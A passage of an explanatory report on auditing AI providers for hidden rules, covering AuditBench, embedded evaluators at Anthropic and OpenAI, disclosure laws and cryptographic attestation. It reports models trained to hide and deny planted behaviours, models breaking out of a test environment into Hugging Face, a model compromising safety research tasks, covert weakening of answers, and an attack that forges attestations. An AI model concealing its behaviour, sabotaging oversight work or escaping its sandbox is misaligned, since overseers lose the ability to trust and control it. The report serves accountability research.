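How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group but only 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which were models trained on conversations and then with KTO. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group. This is discouraging for auditors of commercial models, because developers commonly train behaviour with example answers and ratings, which is closer to the hardest group's training than to the easiest group's.

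### How realistic are planted behaviours?

In some ways, planted behaviours are easier to find than a company's rule would be. The researchers added each behaviour to a finished model through brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small part of a model's internal activity in ways researchers can interpret. A company might instead mix the examples for a rule with millions of others, which could spread the rule's effects more widely.

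The agent also knew that there was a hidden rule to find, whereas a real auditor has to allow for the possibility that a model has none. It was allowed ten guesses as well, but a journalist who accused a company of ten secret policies, only one of which existed, would deserve little trust the next time.

In other ways the test was harder than a real audit. AuditBench trained its models to deny the behaviour, whereas a company with an undisclosed rule may not have done this. The agent also had no training data to search, unlike the successful teams in the 2025 game. That may help explain why inside access looked so much more useful in the game than in AuditBench.

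The biggest difference between AuditBench's behaviours and real rules is that the behaviours were all in the model's weights, whereas a real rule may be in a filter, a system prompt or a routing table. An auditor who examined only the model would miss a rule in any of those places, however good their tools were. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar point about safety in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the finished model reveals little about these.

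### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders had already begun to see some company records. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and received further unpublished evidence on request. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

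In autumn 2026 two companies went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, evaluators would see the material and share their conclusions. This is a form of the trusted-overseer compromise in which the company chooses the overseer.

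Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors with defined tasks: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within that run. According to OpenAI text quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their own terms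 in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
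| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to discuss redactions | Yes, without revealing the content | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
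| Independence | METR lives on donations but gets access and free model use from AI companies | Has done joint research with OpenAI | Takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI approves its staff |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Transluce also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

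### What METR found, and what it could not print

METR's first large study inside Anthropic revealed a difference between what the company had published and what it had written internally, which shows what evaluators can learn from records. The study was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about limits on users. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment.

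In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. The company was less certain in an unpublished version of its Risk Report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its best estimate was a factor slightly under two, which it suspected was too high, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. Nobody could have discovered this difference by questioning Claude. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

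METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, not just information in the narrow categories it announced in October. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

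A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied that it could not provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee could question Anthropic, as Bovens's account of accountability requires, but it could not get the evidence it needed to judge the answers.

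Broad redaction rights are a particular problem when an evaluator finds an undisclosed rule. The rule is non-public information, so a company with the right to remove all non-public information could remove it from the evaluator's report. The evaluator could say that something important was missing, but not what. Under the October terms, METR would have a better chance of publishing a hidden limit on users, unless describing it would reveal customer data or a model's architecture.

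The evaluators might also never come across such a limit. The published tasks concern models that deceive or escape control, and the company's safeguards against such models. None of the evaluators has announced a search for hidden restrictions on customers.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the law would bar an accountant with comparable ties from many audits.

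The strongest part of the criticism concerns METR's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their report, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation. METR still has some influence while the public is watching, because a company that depends on an evaluator's good opinion for its reputation may damage that reputation by removing the evaluator. METR's independence is harder to judge. It contradicted Anthropic on the early-warning threshold and disclosed the extent of the redactions, which a captured evaluator would have had reason to avoid.

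### What employees know

Employees can reveal rules that neither tests nor official visitors find. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. Some of them described "cross-check", a programme that protected celebrities, politicians and other prominent users from some of the enforcement that ordinary users faced. The newspaper reported that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. An internal review had already concluded that the company was not doing what it said in public.

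Researchers with test accounts could hardly have discovered this, because they would have had to break the rules from a celebrity's account. An AI provider could also exempt favoured customers from a filter, and outsiders would find this just as hard to detect. An employee who maintained the list of exemptions would know about it.

Employees can also explain intent, which auditors cannot establish even from the weights. For example, a rater may remember an instruction to mark down answers about a competitor. But one employee often sees only part of a system. An engineer who finds a setting called "reduce detail" may not know whether anyone ever switched it on. Documents help outsiders check an employee's claims, but they may also identify the person who copied them, particularly if few people knew about the rule.

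Embedded evaluators do not replace whistleblowers. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also mean that an employee who tells an evaluator about a hidden rule cannot count on the public hearing of it. Whether the employee can safely report the rule elsewhere depends largely on the law.

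### Businesses that deploy somebody else's model

A business that builds on a provider's model has less inside access than an embedded evaluator, although it may have to answer to its own customers for what the model does. The tutoring company from the toxin example can read its own system prompt and logs. If it uses Anthropic's API, it can also see whether a classifier stopped a request. It cannot see the weights, the training data or the provider's filter settings, and it would get no signal if the provider covertly weakened an answer.

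The company does have one advantage over an outside auditor, because its traffic comes from real students and the provider cannot easily recognise it as a test. It could keep a few hundred questions with known answers, run them every week among its normal requests and investigate if the scores fell. This would catch a broad decline but would probably miss a narrow limit, since a rule affecting 0.03% of requests would touch only 15 of the 50,000 the company might send in a month.

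Running an open model would give the company the weights, but usually not the training records. A business that controls the weights may still not know what it is serving, as Perplexity found with its compressed copy of R1.

Otherwise the company depends on its contract. It could ask the provider to promise to notify it of any safeguard that changes an answer, and to keep a fixed version of the model available for comparison. A hospital chain or a government department might get such terms, but a small tutoring company would probably have to accept the standard ones.

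## Can laws or technical proofs show which rules are being enforced?

A law that made every provider disclose its limits could help even a tutoring company too small to negotiate its own contract. By December 2026, the European Union and California had AI disclosure laws in force, New York was about to follow, and US federal agencies had instructions on what to ask companies that sell them AI. The state laws are mainly about catastrophes and the federal instructions are about political bias, so a hidden limit on ordinary users can easily fall outside all of them.

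### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

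Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its transparency chapter, a provider documents each model and keeps the documents for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office and businesses that build on the model can request relevant information, but the public has no right to it.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, each company that signs must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must include the system prompt, the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. It must also describe every safety measure the company has implemented, which would include a filter against weapons requests. The company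 may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that the description of intended behaviour needs to cover only what could significantly affect systemic risks (large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model). Chan would require precision on those subjects. A rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons, for example, leaves open whether a model may explain general facts about them, which is what the pharmacology student needs to know. Chan also reads the Code as covering the prompts for all of a company's own products. The AI Office could check these against prompts that users have extracted.

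A company must update the report if something undermines its case that the model is safe enough. Otherwise, it must update the report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. A new restriction rarely makes a model more dangerous, so a company that added one just after launch might not have to report it for six months.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on models. It needs such outside information. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from a test environment. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament,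 complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes more information public. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that releases such a model must publish a transparency report that includes any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion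 in damage. The sections on disclosure do not mention system prompts, filters or routing.

A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers give other information only to the state, including incident reports and summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. California has exempted both from its public records law.

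SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. An engineer who revealed a hidden limit on career advice would probably not be protected.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers will have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Like California, New York will keep the incident reports from the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

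California may soon require AI companies to accept independent checks throughout training and deployment. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from 18 November for these checks and for baseline standards set by the state. The recommendations are not yet law. California recently passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

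### What federal agencies can ask

The US government can also demand information as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Disclosing a slant can therefore make it acceptable under the order.

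Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. They must request a model's acceptable use policy, a card describing the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about system prompts, training that affects accuracy, the types of output that filters restrict, and what a seller added to a model it did not develop. Agencies may also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include China's and California's.

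Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. It exempts national security systems and does not require agencies to publish what they learn.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal purchasing memo |
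|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, as a voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Yes | Not until 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| System prompts | Yes | Not specifically | Not specifically | If the agency asks |
| Filters | Yes, as safety measures | In general terms | Much as in California | If the agency asks |
| Routing | Indirectly, through descriptions of the systems that use a model | Not specifically | Not specifically | Not by name |
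| Trained behaviour | Yes, where it affects systemic risk | In general terms | Much as in California | If the agency asks |
| Who receives the information? | Mainly the AI Office, and some business customers | The public, with some reports only for the state | The public, with incident reports only for the state | The agency |

### One hidden limit under these laws

Suppose a provider that also sells cloud storage secretly weakens its chatbot's advice on switching to a competitor. A classifier detects questions about moving files to that competitor, and the software adds an instruction to answer vaguely.

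None of these laws clearly requires the provider to tell the user when a chatbot is withholding help. The AI Act does require notice that a chatbot is an AI, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports, but that notice doesn't have to mention withheld help. The Digital Services Act's requirement to give a statement of reasons was written for content that users supply.

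California's law, SB 53, might require the provider to disclose the limit to the public. The limit applies to everyone, so it could count as a generally applicable restriction. But the provider could reply that this phrase refers to what customers may do with the model, not how well the model answers them. The provider also has to publish a new report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and adding one instruction might not count as either. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so a false denial about cloud storage would not breach that ban. The same doubts would probably apply to New York's law.

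The provider would probably not have to volunteer the limit to a European regulator either, because advice on file storage poses no systemic risk. The Code does call for the system prompt, but its glossary defines this as text the model receives "before a user interaction begins". An instruction that a classifier inserts later seems to fall outside that definition. The AI Office could still ask about the instruction if it had a reason to.

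Businesses that build on the model have a better claim, because the AI Act entitles them to information that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, including deliberate weaknesses. This would help a software company that used the weakened model through the API, but not a person using the provider's own app. A federal agency could also learn of the limit by asking about filters, and might argue that vague answers breach the truthfulness requirement in its contract.

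If the weakened answers are about nerve toxins instead, the limit is a safety measure, so a company that follows the Code must describe it to the AI Office. A large developer in California must publish how it reduces catastrophic risks, but a general description might not reveal that the developer weakens answers. The student would still have no right to be notified.

General consumer law may offer the student more. Both American and European law prohibit companies from misleading customers by leaving out important facts, and someone who pays for a provider's best model could argue that its secret weakening is such a fact. However, the student or a consumer authority would first have to discover the limit.

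### System cards and changelogs

SB 53 lets developers publish their transparency reports as part of a system card, so the quality of these cards now matters legally. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and summarised the findings in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

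Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest test results, because they depended on Anthropic's internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable through the public API. The reviewers also thought Anthropic played down bad news in the card. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result, but under a headline the reviewers considered reassuring. They found a similar decline in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about test material that had leaked into training data.

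The review also criticised Fable 5's covert safeguard, which outsiders knew about only because Anthropic had described it in the card. That description was strong evidence that the safeguard existed, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a practice that embarrassed it. A card that mentions no hidden safeguard is much weaker evidence that there is none, because the company chooses what to include and readers cannot check most of it.

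Changelogs have the same weakness. They help date changes, and the Future of Life Institute could count three logged updates each to Anthropic's prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. But a company that writes its own log can leave out a change or describe it vaguely, as Anthropic did when it revised the Fable 5 card.

### How a provider could prove what it runs

Cryptography can make a log much harder to falsify and connect it to the machine that answers the user. The process has four steps:

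1. The provider puts its system prompt, filter, routing rules and model weights through a hash function. This turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash, typically of 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. The provider enters the hashes in a public log. The log's software combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one final hash represents every entry. Changing an old entry would change the final hash, so anyone who had saved it would notice. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is there, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.
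3. When a server starts, secure hardware computes the hashes of the files it loads and signs them with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. This is attestation.
4. The user's device checks the signature and looks up the hashes in the log. If they match, it encrypts the question so that only the attested server can read it.

Apple has used a system like this since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple wanted to prove that the servers do not keep users' data or let its staff see it. Apple records the hashes of the server software in a public log and has promised to publish the software within 90 days so that researchers can examine it. An iPhone will not send a request to a server whose software is missing from the log.

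A chatbot provider could adapt this design to prove which prompt it uses. Prompts contain details that vary, such as the date, so the provider would hash the template and the code that fills it in. If xAI had done this in July 2025, the hash of the obsolete instructions that came back into use would not have matched any published prompt, and users' devices could have flagged the mismatch before Grok praised Hitler.

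Without the encryption in the last step, a provider could leave the attested server unchanged and put a hidden filter on an ordinary machine in front of it to rewrite incoming questions.

### What the proof costs

Attestation adds fairly little computing overhead once the hardware is in place. Nvidia's H100 chips have a confidential mode that protects and attests the software running on them. In a 2024 benchmark, this mode slowed most language model queries by less than 10%, and the slowdown came mainly from encrypting data going to and from the chip. But the provider also has to redesign its service, and Gomes lists older hardware and large-scale attestation among the practical difficulties.

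A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a certain calculation produced a certain result. It can keep some of the inputs secret and does not depend on trusted hardware. A provider could use one to show that an answer came from the weights whose hash it had published, without revealing the weights. But such proofs take a lot of computing. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. zkGPT, from 2025, needed less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model. At these speeds, a provider could prove a few answers that an auditor had picked at random, but not every answer it gave.

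Another method, which takes less computation, is to save a compact trace of the model's internal activity with each answer. TOPLOC, also from 2025, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes for a 500-token answer. A checker can detect a changed model or prompt in less time than it took to write the answer. But the checker needs a copy of the model's weights, so the method would suit open models or a regulator with access to closed ones.

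### What a proof leaves out

A provider could attest every file and still keep its rule secret. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file, so outsiders can't use the hash of secret weights to find out what the model learned to avoid. If Anthropic had logged the hash of a small add-on that weakened Fable 5's answers, outsiders would have known that a file existed and when it changed, but not what it was for.

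Publishing a prompt lets people read its rules. Publishing a filter or a model is less useful, because even an expert cannot read rules from the weights, and attackers could use a published filter to practise evading it. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* also warns that a provider could write prompts to please a regulator while relying on fine-tuning to make the model behave differently. Officials who checked only the prompt's wording would certify the provider's stated intention without verifying the model's behaviour.

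Attested tests are a partial answer. In 2025 researchers built a prototype, Attestable Audits, that runs a test inside secure hardware and signs the score together with the model's hash. A provider could use this to prove that the model now serving customers got 80% on a toxicology test, without handing over the weights. The score would cover only the subjects tested, so auditors would still have to know which subjects to test.

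Attestation also depends on the hardware keeping its keys secret. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that sign attestations on Intel systems, and could use them to make unprotected work on Nvidia chips appear protected. The attack requires physical access to the server, which limits the danger from strangers, but a provider that wants to hide a rule may own the server.

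Even with these limits, a proof can establish that the provider is not secretly giving a critic a different prompt from everyone else, if every user's device checks against the same log. No policy document can establish this. It is close to the procedural regularity that Kroll and colleagues wanted.

### Notices for users and filings for regulators

A law could fill the largest gap by requiring a statement of reasons for AI answers, modelled on the European notices for removed posts. Users would learn from it that a safeguard had acted, its general category, and whether it had blocked, rerouted or weakened the answer. They could also learn who had imposed the limit, since a student may otherwise blame the AI provider for a tutoring company's rule.

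The effort involved is a weak reason not to tell users about a decision a classifier has already made. Anthropic's API already returns the category of a blocked request, so passing it on to the user should take little work. Trained behaviour is harder to disclose. When a model gives a cautious answer because of its weights, there is no separate decision for software to report. A provider can describe such limits only in general terms, in a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, unless it trains the model to flag when it is holding back.

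A notice that names only a general category gives attackers little help. A more practical danger is that providers would comply by using useless labels, like YouTube's keyword "other". A law would have to specify the categories and let someone check how providers used them.

Providers could instead file the details confidentially with a regulator. They would submit their filters' settings, error rates and internal guidelines, and explain any limit they did not announce to users. This addresses much of the concern about trade secrets, and parts of it already exist in the EU's Model Reports and California's summaries of internal risks. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports securely among states. With sharing, each state would not have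 to build its own expertise from nothing.

Security is a stronger objection to filing than to notices, because an archive of every provider's filter settings would be a valuable target for hackers, and each additional state with access would give them another way in. A regulator also needs enough skilled people to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A filing also doesn't help the person who relied on a weakened answer unless the regulator can order the provider to tell them.

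Filing and attestation would work better together than separately. A regulator could read the filter, approve or challenge it, and record its hash in the public log. Users' devices could then confirm that the filter in use was the one the regulator had reviewed. The provider would not have to publish the filter, but it could not file one version and run another without defeating the security of its own hardware.
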